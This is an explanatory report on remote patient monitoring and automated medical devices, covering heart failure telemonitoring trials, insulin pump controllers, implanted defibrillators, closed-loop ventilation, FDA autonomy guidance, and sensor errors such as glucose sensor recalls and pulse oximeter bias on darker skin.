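Trials of home monitoring for heart failure have been larger than those of ward monitoring, but their results are also mixed. In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the body, so rapid weight gain can be an early warning. In *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure*, Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues (2010) asked patients to phone an automated system every day and report their symptoms and weight, which clinicians then reviewed. Among 1,653 patients, 52.3% of those with monitoring died or returned to hospital within six months, compared with 51.5% of those without. Many patients stopped calling, and by the last week only 55% were still using the system at least three times a week.

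A German trial had a better result. Koehler, Koehler and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure*, randomly assigned 1,571 patients to be monitored or not. Devices sent the monitored patients' weight, blood pressure, ECG and oxygen saturation every day to a centre with doctors and nurses on duty around the clock. Deaths were 7.9 per 100 patients a year with monitoring and 11.3 without. Monitored patients also lost fewer days to death or unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays, about 18 a year against 24. The two trials enrolled different patients eight years apart, so the round-the-clock centre may not fully explain the better result.

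Implanted sensors can give an earlier warning, because pressure in the artery to the lungs often rises before weight does. *Haemodynamic-guided management of heart failure* (Lindenfeld, Zile and colleagues, 2021), a trial of 1,000 patients, found 12% fewer deaths and heart failure events with such a sensor, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Remote haemodynamic monitoring of pulmonary arterial pressures in patients with chronic heart failure* (Brugts, Radhoe and colleagues, 2023) found 44% fewer hospital admissions for heart failure among 348 Dutch patients.

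Heart failure teams have two advantages over a ward nurse with a saturation alert. Fluid usually builds up over days, so one reading a day can be fast enough. The teams also have a standard response to a rising weight or pressure, which is to adjust the patient's diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid.

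## Which treatment decisions do machines already make from sensor data?

The warnings described so far all go to a person who decides what to do, but some devices adjust or deliver treatment automatically. An insulin pump can change its dose every few minutes while its owner sleeps, and an implanted defibrillator can shock the heart before anyone else knows that something is wrong. Each device controls only one or two treatments.

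### From display to action

In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a scale of autonomy in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the scale runs from non-directive information through action-directing information to supervised action and fully autonomous action. The scale also fits older devices that follow simple rules.

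| Step | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-directive information | Shows a reading or a risk and leaves the response open | Software that predicts a future heart attack |
| Action-directing information | Recommends a particular action | Alert that tells a nurse to call the rapid response team |
| Supervised action | Acts while a person watches and can overrule it | Intensive care ventilator that changes its own settings |
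| Fully autonomous action | Acts without approval, often too fast for a veto | Implanted defibrillator |

The first example is close to one MedTech Dive gives for the lowest step. The other placements are approximate, because one device can work at several steps. For example, an insulin pump that raises its dose at 3 a.m. is fully autonomous in practice because its owner is asleep, but at lunch the same pump waits for its owner to enter the meal.

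A veto protects the patient only if somebody is watching and has time to use it. A machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it, which is one of the risks of autonomy that Heather Agler, an FDA official, lists in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026).

The FDA paper combines the scale with a second one that rates the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, and risk rises along both. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the FDA paper does not specify how much evidence each combination would need or how the combinations relate to the FDA's existing device classes. The FDA paper only requests comments, so no manufacturer has to follow it yet.

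Long before the FDA published its scale, researchers expected machines to take over some of these decisions. In 2014, Grossglauser and Saner wrote about autonomous decision-making in *Data-driven healthcare* and named chronic disease and implanted devices among the fields big data would change. Machines now make treatment decisions in both fields, but they mostly use very little data. An insulin pump that receives a glucose reading every five minutes gets 288 a day. Some of the automation is also much older than the forecast. Surgeons first implanted an automatic defibrillator in a patient in 1980.

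### How automated insulin delivery works

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. A complete lack of insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids, within hours. Too much insulin can make a person confused or unconscious.

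Automated insulin delivery repeats the same cycle all day:

1. A thin sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between cells and sends the reading to a pump or phone. Glucose in this fluid lags several minutes behind glucose in the blood.
2. Software called a controller predicts where glucose is heading from recent readings, the insulin still active in the body and any meals the user has entered.
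3. The controller chooses a dose. Approved systems adjust delivery every 5 to 10 minutes, according to *Closed-loop therapy*.
4. Safety limits cap the dose, and the controller reduces or stops delivery if it predicts low glucose.
5. The pump delivers the insulin through a small tube under the skin, and the next reading starts the cycle again.

Approved systems use three main types of controller. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds together three responses to the error e, the difference between measured glucose and the target:

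insulin rate = K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of past errors) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

The first term responds to high glucose now, the second to glucose that has been high for a long time, and the third to glucose that is rising quickly. Designers choose the constants K₁, K₂ and K₃. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the body to predict glucose under several possible dosing plans. It picks the best plan, carries out only the first few minutes of it, and plans again with the next reading. Fuzzy logic calculates doses from a specialist's rules of thumb, such as giving much more insulin when glucose is high and rising fast.

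In all three, the pump can add insulin but cannot remove it. If the controller gives too much, it can only stop the pump and sound an alarm so that the person eats sugar. Designers therefore make the controllers cautious.

If the sensor signal disappears, systems typically warn the user and return to a background rate that the user or clinic programmed. This is safer than stopping the pump, which could lead to ketoacidosis, or continuing a large correction without readings. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, warn that a gap in the data is still especially troublesome if the user has to change the sensor while glucose is rising or falling quickly. Treatment also fails if the pump's tube comes loose, because the insulin never reaches the body even if the controller calculates the right dose.

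### One dose worked through

Suppose glucose is 200 mg/dL and the target is 120. One unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and 0.6 units from earlier doses are still active. A simple controller would calculate:

dose = (200 − 120) / 50 − 0.6 = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 unit

The controller must subtract the active insulin because insulin under the skin works slowly, over several hours. Five minutes after a dose, the sensor may still read about 200 mg/dL. A controller that ignored earlier doses would then give another 1.6 units. Over half an hour it would give six doses, or 9.6 units, enough to lower glucose by 480 mg/dL.

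The calculation also depends on an accurate sensor, and manufacturers have recalled some glucose sensors because of wrong readings. If the person's true glucose is 140 when the sensor reads 200, the new unit and the 0.6 units already active will bring it down to 60, which is below 70, the usual limit for low glucose.

Unlike this formula, real controllers use the predicted glucose as well as the current reading. If glucose is 200 mg/dL but falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it will be about 140 in half an hour. For that value, the formula gives only 0.4 units, before subtracting active insulin.

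Automated insulin controllers also divide the dose, so that they can correct earlier decisions as new readings arrive. Control-IQ, a widely used commercial controller, gives 60% of a calculated correction, at most once an hour, and otherwise adjusts the background rate. OpenAPS, an open-source algorithm that people with diabetes and their families developed, gives tiny extra doses early and reduces the background rate to compensate. Lal and colleagues explain that this makes the insulin act sooner.

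Some controllers also recalculate how strongly insulin affects the user. One unit of insulin might lower glucose by 50 mg/dL on a quiet day but by much more after exercise. OpenAPS has more adjustable settings than any other system, which helps experienced users but makes it harder to set up. Few specialists know enough about its algorithm to choose the best settings.

### What the insulin trials found

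The main measure in these trials is time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Common goals are more than 70% of the day in range and less than 4% below it.

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) reports the pivotal trial of Control-IQ, which included 168 people aged 14 to 71. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59% in the comparison group, which used a glucose sensor and an insulin pump without closed-loop control. The closed-loop group also spent less time below 70 mg/dL, by 0.88 percentage points, or about 13 minutes a day. The controller therefore lowered high glucose without causing more low glucose, which is difficult to do by hand.

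In 2022, Burnside and colleagues published a trial of the open-source system OpenAPS on Android phones. Lal and colleagues describe the trial as a landmark. For 24 weeks, 97 children and adults used either OpenAPS or a pump without automation. At the end, time in range was 71% with OpenAPS and 55% without it.

Users in both trials necessarily knew which treatment they were receiving, and both trials measured glucose rather than eye or kidney disease. But time in range is a much better-supported measure than, for example, minutes of low oxygen saturation on a surgical ward, because earlier trials had established that lower average glucose reduces long-term complications of type 1 diabetes.

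The benefit seems to extend to type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, combined ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found that automated insulin delivery increased time in range by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day.

Results in ordinary use depend on how much work the users do. *Closed-loop therapy* reviewed six approved systems, all of them hybrid, meaning that the controller adjusts insulin between meals but the user has to announce each meal. Most also require the user to estimate the meal's carbohydrate content. The iLet doesn't, but the user still has to tell it when they are eating. Lal and colleagues note that many users of commercial systems still miss the recommended glucose targets, and that younger people in particular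 find it hard to enter every meal accurately.

A simpler meal announcement may be enough for some people. In a trial of 32 adults that Lal and colleagues describe, participants entered every meal as 50 grams of carbohydrate and took a fixed dose that suited their usual meal size. Time in range was 79%, compared with 73% when they used conventional treatment without automation. The trial did not compare the fixed entry with accurate carbohydrate counting, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost by using the fixed entry.

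### Insulin delivery without meal announcements

Meals are difficult for a controller because food can raise glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. A person who announces a meal can take insulin before eating. Otherwise, the controller detects the meal only when glucose begins to rise, so the insulin is delivered late.

*Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* measured the effect of a missed mealtime dose in adults with type 1 diabetes. They ate a standard meal at 11:00 without their usual dose and relied on a closed-loop system designed for announced meals. Over an eight-hour session, their glucose was in range 40% of the time with standard insulin and 49% with a faster type. With only 17 people in the analysis, the difference was not statistically significant. Both results are far below the 71% in the Control-IQ trial, although time in range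 would naturally be lower over eight hours that include a missed dose than over a whole day.

Other controllers are designed to respond more aggressively when glucose rises unexpectedly. The longest trial of one in type 1 diabetes, CLOSE-IT, tested OpenAPS on Android phones. All participants announced meals for the first 12 weeks, then were randomly assigned to continue or stop for another 12 weeks. According to preliminary results in the review by Lal and colleagues, average time in range was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. After adjustment, time in range was 2.2 percentage points lower without announcements, or about 32 minutes a day, with a confidence interval from about 89 minutes less to 24 minutes more. This met the trial's definition of "non-inferior", but a possible loss of an hour and a half a day may matter to some people.

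Pancreas4ALL, a smaller trial of the same software, had similar results. At a residential camp, 16 adolescents spent three days with each of three methods: full carbohydrate entry, a rough description of the meal, and no announcement. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% with all three. Glucose was below 54 mg/dL, a more serious low, 1.05% of the time with full carbohydrate entry and 0.0% with the other two methods. Three supervised days per method are too few to show how the system would perform at home. The review also has an author affiliated with OpenAPS, which could influence its account of these trials.

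People with type 2 diabetes may be better candidates for automated insulin delivery because many still make some of their own insulin. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a crossover trial in 26 adults on dialysis, whose kidney failure makes insulin doses harder to judge. They used CamAPS HX, a system that does not require users to enter meals. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the system and 37.7% with conventional treatment, and below 70 mg/dL 0.1% and 0.2% of the time, respectively. One participant had severe low glucose during the closed-loop period, but the algorithm was not running at the time.

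These results are encouraging, although 53% in range is well below the usual goal. A larger trial, COYOTE, is designed to compare CamAPS HX with standard insulin treatment in 244 adults with type 2 diabetes over 26 weeks. According to its protocol, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*, the main outcome is HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months.

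Even a system that works without meal announcements is not fully automatic. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" settings in CamAPS HX that let users make dosing stronger or weaker. Users of other systems may still have to report exercise, and all users have to replace sensors and deal with failed equipment. Lal and colleagues call a system "fully closed-loop" only if users can set and forget it for days at a time. They write that by January 2026, regulators had not cleared any commercial system for type 1 diabetes for use without meal announcements, so open-source software was the only option outside trials.

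### Implanted defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart for dangerous rhythms and treats them with electrical pulses or a shock. The most dangerous is ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver and pump almost no blood. A person in this state loses consciousness within seconds, and the chance of survival falls by roughly 7% to 10% for each minute without a shock. The ICD therefore delivers treatment without waiting for someone to approve it.

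Most ICDs sense the heartbeat through a wire in the lower right chamber of the heart. The device measures the interval between beats, which is 300 milliseconds at 200 beats a minute. If enough recent intervals are shorter than a set limit, for example 30 of the last 40, the device classifies the rhythm as fast.

A fast rate alone does not prove that the rhythm is dangerous. Exercise raises the heart rate too, and so does atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that starts in the upper chambers. The ICD therefore applies further tests:

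- A gradual increase suggests exercise, while a sudden jump suggests an abnormal rhythm.
- Irregular intervals suggest atrial fibrillation.
- A signal shaped like the patient's normal heartbeat suggests that the rhythm began above the lower chambers.
- If the device has a second wire in an upper chamber, it can compare the rates of the upper and lower chambers.

At the highest heart rates, many ICDs skip these tests because a delay could be fatal. For a fast but organised rhythm, the device may first try a short burst of rapid pacing, which is usually painless. If that fails, or if the rhythm is too fast for pacing, it charges for several seconds, usually checks the rhythm again, and delivers a shock.

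A patient can die if the defibrillator misses an episode. An inappropriate shock is painful and frightening, and can occur while the patient is driving or climbing stairs. A more sensitive setting misses fewer episodes but causes more inappropriate shocks. At 200 beats a minute, the device needs at least 3.6 seconds to count 12 fast beats and 9 seconds to count 30. Many brief episodes end by themselves during the longer count.

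For years, cardiologists preferred implanted defibrillators to respond quickly, but a large trial found that this was worse for patients. Moss, Schuger and colleagues (2012), in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups. In the first group, conventionally programmed devices treated heart rates of 170 beats per minute or more after a few seconds. Devices in the second group treated only rates of 200 or more. Those in the third waited a full minute before treating rates between 170 and 199, and less time at higher rates.

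Both newer settings, the 200-beat limit and the delay of a few seconds before treatment, reduced the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by more than three quarters. Over an average of 1.4 years, 6.6% of patients with conventional settings died, compared with 3.2% of those with the 200-beat limit. With the delayed settings, 4.3% died, but the difference from the conventional settings could have been due to chance.

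Inappropriate shocks are now less common but still occur. *Subcutaneous or Transvenous Defibrillator Therapy* (Knops et al., 2020) compared ICDs that have a wire in the heart with a newer type whose wire lies under the skin of the chest. Over four years, 7.3% of patients with a wire in the heart and 9.7% of those with a wire under the skin had at least one inappropriate shock, or about 2% a year. Missed episodes are harder to count, because a patient who dies at home may leave no evidence except a recording in the device.

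### The ACTiVE ventilation trial

Self-adjusting ventilators are closer to supervised action, since intensive care staff are nearby and can change the settings. The largest trial of one is ACTiVE, which included patients at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. JAMA published it online in December 2025 as *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026).

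The ventilator measured oxygen saturation with a pulse oximeter and also measured carbon dioxide in the patient's exhaled air. If carbon dioxide was too high, the ventilator increased the amount of air per minute, using the combination of breath size and breathing rate that took the least work. If saturation was too low, it could increase the oxygen concentration or the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. When a patient began to breathe independently, it gradually reduced its support.

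The targets depended on the diagnosis. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE* lists an oxygen saturation target of 92% to 96% for most patients and 95% to 99% for those with a brain injury. Staff could override the targets at any time, and they controlled some settings manually for patients with a brain injury or long-term high carbon dioxide.

In the comparison group, staff followed a written protocol for protecting the lungs and checked at least three times a day whether each patient needed less support. The trial therefore compared automation with careful manual ventilation, which is harder to beat than the care a busy hospital usually provides.

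| Outcome | Closed loop (602 patients) | Conventional (599 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days by day 28, median | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Death within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Time on the ventilator among survivors | 3.3 days | 2.6 days |
| Severe low blood oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment, mainly turning the patient face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

Ventilator-free days are the days a patient is alive and breathing without the machine. Patients who die score zero. The median was slightly higher with closed-loop ventilation, but the odds ratio of 0.91 slightly favoured conventional ventilation, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.06. The trial found no benefit from either method on its main outcome.

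Severe low oxygen and rescue treatments were less common with the closed loop, but these differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. Ventilation quality was better, meaning settings and measurements more often fell within ranges the researchers had defined as favourable. They had enough data to judge this in only 13% of patients (about 156), who may not represent the rest.

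ACTiVE's results are reassuring, but they don't rule out a modest increase in deaths with closed-loop ventilation. The trial was sized to detect a difference of 1.5 ventilator-free days, and the confidence interval for deaths ran from a 14% lower to a 25% higher risk with the closed loop. The analysis also left out about a fifth of the randomised patients because the researchers could not obtain consent, though the share left out was similar in both groups. The Bottom Line therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the trial "establishes safety" for this type of ventilator.

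Automation may still be worthwhile if it gives similar results with less work. Staff kept patients in the closed-loop group on the automatic mode for a median of 96% of the time, so they seem to have found it practical. Agler suggests that such ventilators could let staff look after more patients in a pandemic. Testing this would require counting manual adjustments and staff hours in a trial, ideally in hospitals with fewer specialists than those in ACTiVE.

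### Anaesthesia and blood pressure

Closed loops also control drugs during operations, with an anaesthetist present. One kind adjusts an anaesthetic according to the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 that software calculates from electrical signals at the forehead. Lower numbers indicate deeper anaesthesia. In *A Multicenter Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Anesthesia Delivery System* (2016), Puri, Mathew and colleagues compared automatic with manual control in 242 patients in India. Automatic control kept the index within 10 points of its target 81% of the time, compared with 55% for manual control.

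Another kind of machine adjusts norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Joosten and colleagues (2021) tested a computer-controlled infusion and software that advised on fluids in 38 patients having major surgery. Blood pressure was more than 10% below the patient's usual level for 1.2% of the operation with computer assistance and 21.5% when staff adjusted treatment by hand.

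Computers should do well on these measures because they can adjust a drug every few seconds and do nothing else, whereas an anaesthetist also has to manage the airway, bleeding and the surgeon's requests. Both trials were too small to show whether steadier control reduces deaths or organ damage. It may not, since the ventilators in ACTiVE also controlled their targets well without improving the main outcome.

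A blood pressure loop can also give the wrong dose if its sensor moves. The sensor for an arterial line hangs beside the patient, and its height affects the reading. If it slips 30 centimetres below the heart, it reads about 22 mmHg too high. The controller would then reduce norepinephrine in a patient whose true pressure might already be low. An anaesthetist could spot the mistake by looking at the sensor, but may check it less often when the treatment is automated.

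### Where a closed loop makes sense

The devices that work best tend to have a target that a sensor can measure, feedback that arrives quickly, a limited action, and a safe default if something fails. The table applies these four conditions to the systems above and to a deteriorating patient on an ordinary ward. The defaults shown are typical, not universal.

| System | Target | Feedback | Action | Default |
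|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Glucose in range | Reading in minutes, full effect in hours | Change one drug | Preset background rate |
| Defibrillator | Dangerous rhythm ends | Seconds | Pace or shock | Withhold treatment |
| Ventilator | Oxygen and carbon dioxide in range | Breaths to minutes | Change breathing support | Keep last safe settings and alarm |
| Norepinephrine pump | Blood pressure in range | Minutes | Change one drug | Hold the rate and alert staff |
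| Deteriorating ward patient | No single number | Minutes to days | Many possible treatments | Call a nurse or doctor |

Insulin delivery only partly meets the condition for quick feedback, so meals are still the hardest part. Faster insulin would probably help more than a faster processor because the delay is in the body. The defibrillator's default of withholding a shock is not completely safe either, since it can be fatal, but it is acceptable because a patient whose device withholds treatment is usually no worse off than one without a device.

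Ward care lacks two of the conditions for automation, a target and a limited action. Low oxygen saturation could come from a slipped probe, a blood clot in the lung, too much opioid or fluid around the lungs, and each needs a different response. A system could safely automate part of the response, such as adjusting oxygen within set limits, but someone would still have to find the cause. Otherwise, extra oxygen might keep the reading normal while the patient got worse.

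A closed loop also has little advantage if people can respond in time. The heart failure teams described earlier can review a pressure reading once a day and change a diuretic the same afternoon. Automating that decision might save staff time, but unlike with a defibrillator, the patient would gain little from being treated a few hours earlier.

### Robots and AI agents

Surgical robots already perform limited actions without a person directing every movement. Agler gives the example of Moon Surgical's Maestro, which uses machine learning to recognise surgical instruments and moves the camera to keep a chosen one in view. A wrong movement can interrupt the surgeon's view, but the software does not cut tissue. The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*.

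The FDA has not settled how to assess more autonomous robots. Its draft guidance of September 2026 covers robots that a qualified practitioner controls or supervises but excludes autonomous ones, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). The FDA held a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. Its announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), said the aim was to gather experience that could help the agency weigh their benefits and risks. Medmarc also reports that ARPA-H, a US government research agency, is offering up to $175.3 million over five years for projects that include autonomous robots to treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

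Adding autonomy can also change how the FDA reviews a device. Agler warns manufacturers that a moderate-risk device that begins to act independently may move into the category that needs premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review.

AI agents plan and carry out tasks with several steps, often using other software. They pose a different problem because they can take a much wider range of actions. According to Covington, the FDA does not propose separate rules for agents in its August paper, but asks whether they need extra evaluation and oversight. Some agents may not count as medical devices, depending on what they do.

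An agent that could read a patient's sensor streams, order blood tests and change several drugs would not meet the condition that its actions be limited. Its designers could restrict it to one pump, with a maximum dose and a preset rate to fall back on, and test it much like an insulin controller. That would make it safer, but it would also have to work better than the much simpler controllers that already handle tasks with one target and one drug.

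## What makes the data or the model wrong?

A controller or an early warning score can work as designed and still give a wrong answer if its input is wrong. Errors can begin in the sensor, the data link or the model, and some appear only after a hospital has used a system for months. Sensor errors are often the hardest for software to detect, because later steps usually treat a plausible reading as correct.

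### Glucose sensors that read too low

Abbott announced on 24 November 2025 that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors gave readings below the wearer's true glucose (Abbott, 2025). It traced the fault to one of several production lines. That line had supplied about 3 million sensors to the US, and Abbott estimated that about half had already expired or been used.

Someone who sees a false low reading may eat sugar they don't need, or skip or delay insulin. By the time of the announcement, Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the US, and seven deaths, none in the US. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* gives totals of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. Abbott associated these reports with the fault, but some of the injuries may have had other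 causes, and other injuries may have gone unreported.

Abbott's announcement attributes the discovery of the fault to internal testing, but its customer page, *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION*, attributes it to users who reported false low readings. Both may be true if the complaints prompted the tests. Either way, the fault was discovered only after people had worn the sensors.

Abbott had recalled three lots of Libre 3 sensors in July 2024 for the opposite fault, readings that were too high. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* lists two injuries and no deaths. MedTech Dive reports that an Abbott spokesperson said at the time that the recall might affect less than 1% of US users. False high readings are more immediately dangerous because they can lead to an insulin overdose and loss of consciousness within hours. The later recall probably involved more injuries because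 it covered far more sensors, so the two totals don't show which kind of error is worse.

Some of the sensors in the 2025 recall could have controlled insulin pumps. Abbott's *The easy choice for your patients using AID systems*, a 2026 brochure, lists four automated systems that work with the Libre 3 Plus: iLet, Omnipod 5, t:slim X2 and twiist. The FDA's recall notice also explains how people with a connected insulin device can find their sensor's serial number. Neither the notice nor Abbott's announcement states how many of the injured people used such a pump, so it is unclear how much of the harm involved automatic dosing.

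In the earlier dosing example, a true glucose of 200 mg/dL called for 1.0 unit of insulin. If everything else stays the same but the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too low, the controller calculates:

dose = (140 − 120) / 50 − 0.6 = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 units

The pump therefore gives none. If the error lasts, the controller goes on adjusting insulin until the sensor reads the target of 120, when true glucose is 180, the top of the usual range. The controller would also treat a true glucose of 130 as 70 and cut back insulin to prevent a low.

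Software cannot easily detect a constant error like this, because the changes from one reading to the next are still correct. A blood glucose meter can reveal it, and both Abbott and the FDA advise using one when readings don't match symptoms. But a sleeping person will not notice symptoms, and many people use automated delivery mainly for the nights. A daily check with a meter would be safer, although it would bring back some of the work the sensor was meant to remove.

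### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Pulse oximeters tend to show a higher value on darker skin than on lighter skin at the same true oxygen saturation. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites the study that made the problem widely known. It reports that among patients whose oximeter showed 92% to 96%, true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. Experiments on live pigs in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* suggest that pigment causes the error by making the red-light signal respond less to changes in saturation.

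*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of fingertip oximeter that England's health service had given to COVID-19 patients for use at home. The researchers compared each of 11,018 readings from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units with a sample of arterial blood, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity. Readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

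That small difference had a large effect on missed cases. Patients at home were supposed to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less. When true saturation was 92% or less, oximeters showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin, depending on the oximeter model. False alarms were less common on dark skin.

A difference of one percentage point can matter a lot. If a patient's readings have a standard deviation of two points, about 23% of them will be above 94% when their average is 92.5%, and about 40% when it is 93.5%.

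All five oximeters read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, so they understate how far a patient's saturation has fallen. Comparing patients with their own baseline corrects only part of the error. Martin and colleagues still advise clinicians to give trends more weight than single readings, especially in patients with darker skin. The error may be smaller in people at home, because the patients tested were critically ill and poor blood flow to the fingers makes the bias worse.

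EquiOx, a San Francisco study of 631 intensive care patients enrolled between 2022 and 2024, found a smaller difference, according to the American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* (2025). The oximeter mostly read too low, by a median of 1.7 points, and the adjusted difference between patients with dark and light skin was 0.5 points. But the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports that 20% of readings were too high, and that these were more likely in patients with dark skin, poor circulation or low oxygen. An oximeter that reads slightly low on average can therefore miss the patients who most need oxygen.

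Regulation has been slow to respond. Martin and colleagues point out that the current international standard requires tests on only ten people and sets no requirement for skin tone. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* describes draft guidance from January 2025 that would recommend tests on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. The draft would accept a difference of 1.5 points across a slightly wider range of skin tones than Martin and colleagues compared, so most of the five models they tested might pass. Martin and colleagues suggest that regulators consider stricter limits. In October 2026, the final guidance was still only a second-tier priority for the FDA's 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

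In hospital, an arterial blood sample can show whether a doubtful reading is correct. There is no equivalent test at home, and the FDA advises people to watch their symptoms as well as the reading.

### How accurate are wearable ward sensors?

Wearable sensors measure heart rate well and most other vital signs less well. *Reliability of an all-in-one wearable sensor for continuous vital signs monitoring* (Breteler, Leigard and colleagues, 2025) compared a chest sensor, with attachments for the ear and armpit, against bedside monitors in 70 patients at four European hospitals. *Performance of Continuous Digital Monitoring of Vital Signs with a Wearable Sensor* (Joshi, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) compared a different chest sensor against nurses' measurements in 500 patients at a London hospital. The table gives the average error and, in brackets, the range that should contain 95% of errors.

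| Vital sign | Breteler and colleagues | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, beats a minute | 0.0 (−3.5 to 3.4) | 3.6 (−10.9 to 18.1) |
| Breathing rate, breaths a minute | 1.5 (−3.7 to 7.5) | −2.7 (−10.9 to 5.5) |
| Oxygen saturation, percentage points | 0.4 (−3.1 to 4.0) | Not compared |
| Mean blood pressure, mmHg | 8.9 (−23.3 to 41.2) | Not compared |
| Temperature, °C | −0.6 (−1.7 to 0.6) | −0.6 (−1.7 to 0.6) |

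Breathing rate matters most here because early warning scores depend on it. A rate of 25 breaths a minute scores three points on the National Early Warning Score and a rate of 17 scores none, so an error of eight breaths, well within the range in the London study, could remove all three points. Some of the disagreement may come from the nurses rather than the sensor. They mostly recorded rates between 16 and 20, most often 18, and Joshi and colleagues suspect that some of them wrote down what they expected to find.

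Blood pressure was the worst measurement, and Breteler and colleagues call its accuracy unacceptably low. The sensor could show a healthy-looking 100 mmHg for a patient whose true mean pressure was a dangerously low 60. It estimated pressure from pulse travel time, as the wrist monitor in the Wake Forest trial did. Drugs that narrow or widen the blood vessels also change that time, so the estimate may fail in patients whose blood pressure staff are already treating. Breteler and colleagues note that the maker of the Wake Forest monitor based its accuracy figures on volunteers in a laboratory.

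Live readings are probably less accurate than the table suggests. Breteler and colleagues removed impossible values and smoothed the rest over 15 minutes before comparing them. A simpler analysis of the same data gave wider ranges, for example −6.7 to 7.6 points for oxygen saturation. Few of their patients had low saturation, so the study provides little evidence about accuracy at low levels, where it matters most.

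Some sensor faults are easy to recognise. The temperature readings often dropped below 34 °C and then immediately returned to normal. Body temperature cannot change that quickly, so the thermometer had probably lost contact with the skin. Software can reject such values and compare readings that should agree, such as the heart rate from the ECG and the pulse rate from the oximeter. For blood pressure, the practical check is for a nurse to measure it with an ordinary cuff.

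### Gaps, late data and lost connections

A sensor may be accurate while its readings arrive late or never. Joshi and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of wearable sensors in which 13% to 34% of the data was lost in transmission. In their own study, if a patient left the ward, the sensor stored up to three hours of readings and uploaded them when the patient returned. The record would then look complete, but nobody would have received a warning if the patient had deteriorated while waiting for a scan.

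The risk also depends on how the lost readings are distributed, which the average loss doesn't show. A ten-minute average is still reliable if a link drops one in five readings at random, but if the same 20% is lost in one block, the patient is unmonitored for 4.8 hours a day. Joshi and colleagues found that invalid readings tended to cluster, for example while patients talked or ate. They chose a ten-minute averaging window because a six-minute window left too many periods without enough data, and windows of 16 or 18 minutes could hide an early change.

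Missing data is dangerous because a disconnected patient can look stable. Most alert systems send a message only when a reading crosses a limit, so they send none for either a stable patient or a disconnected one. If the screen keeps showing the last oxygen saturation value, perhaps 96%, the disconnected patient looks well. Deterioration can itself cause the gap, since a confused patient may pull off a sensor, sweat may loosen an electrode, and cold fingers weaken an oximeter's signal.

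The usual remedy is for each device to send a regular signal that it is working, and for the system to alert staff when the signal stops. Screens should also show the age of each reading and clear it once it is too old to act on. These alerts add to the technical alarms that are already frequent on many wards, so a hospital has to decide, for each kind of patient, how long a signal can be missing before staff are alerted.

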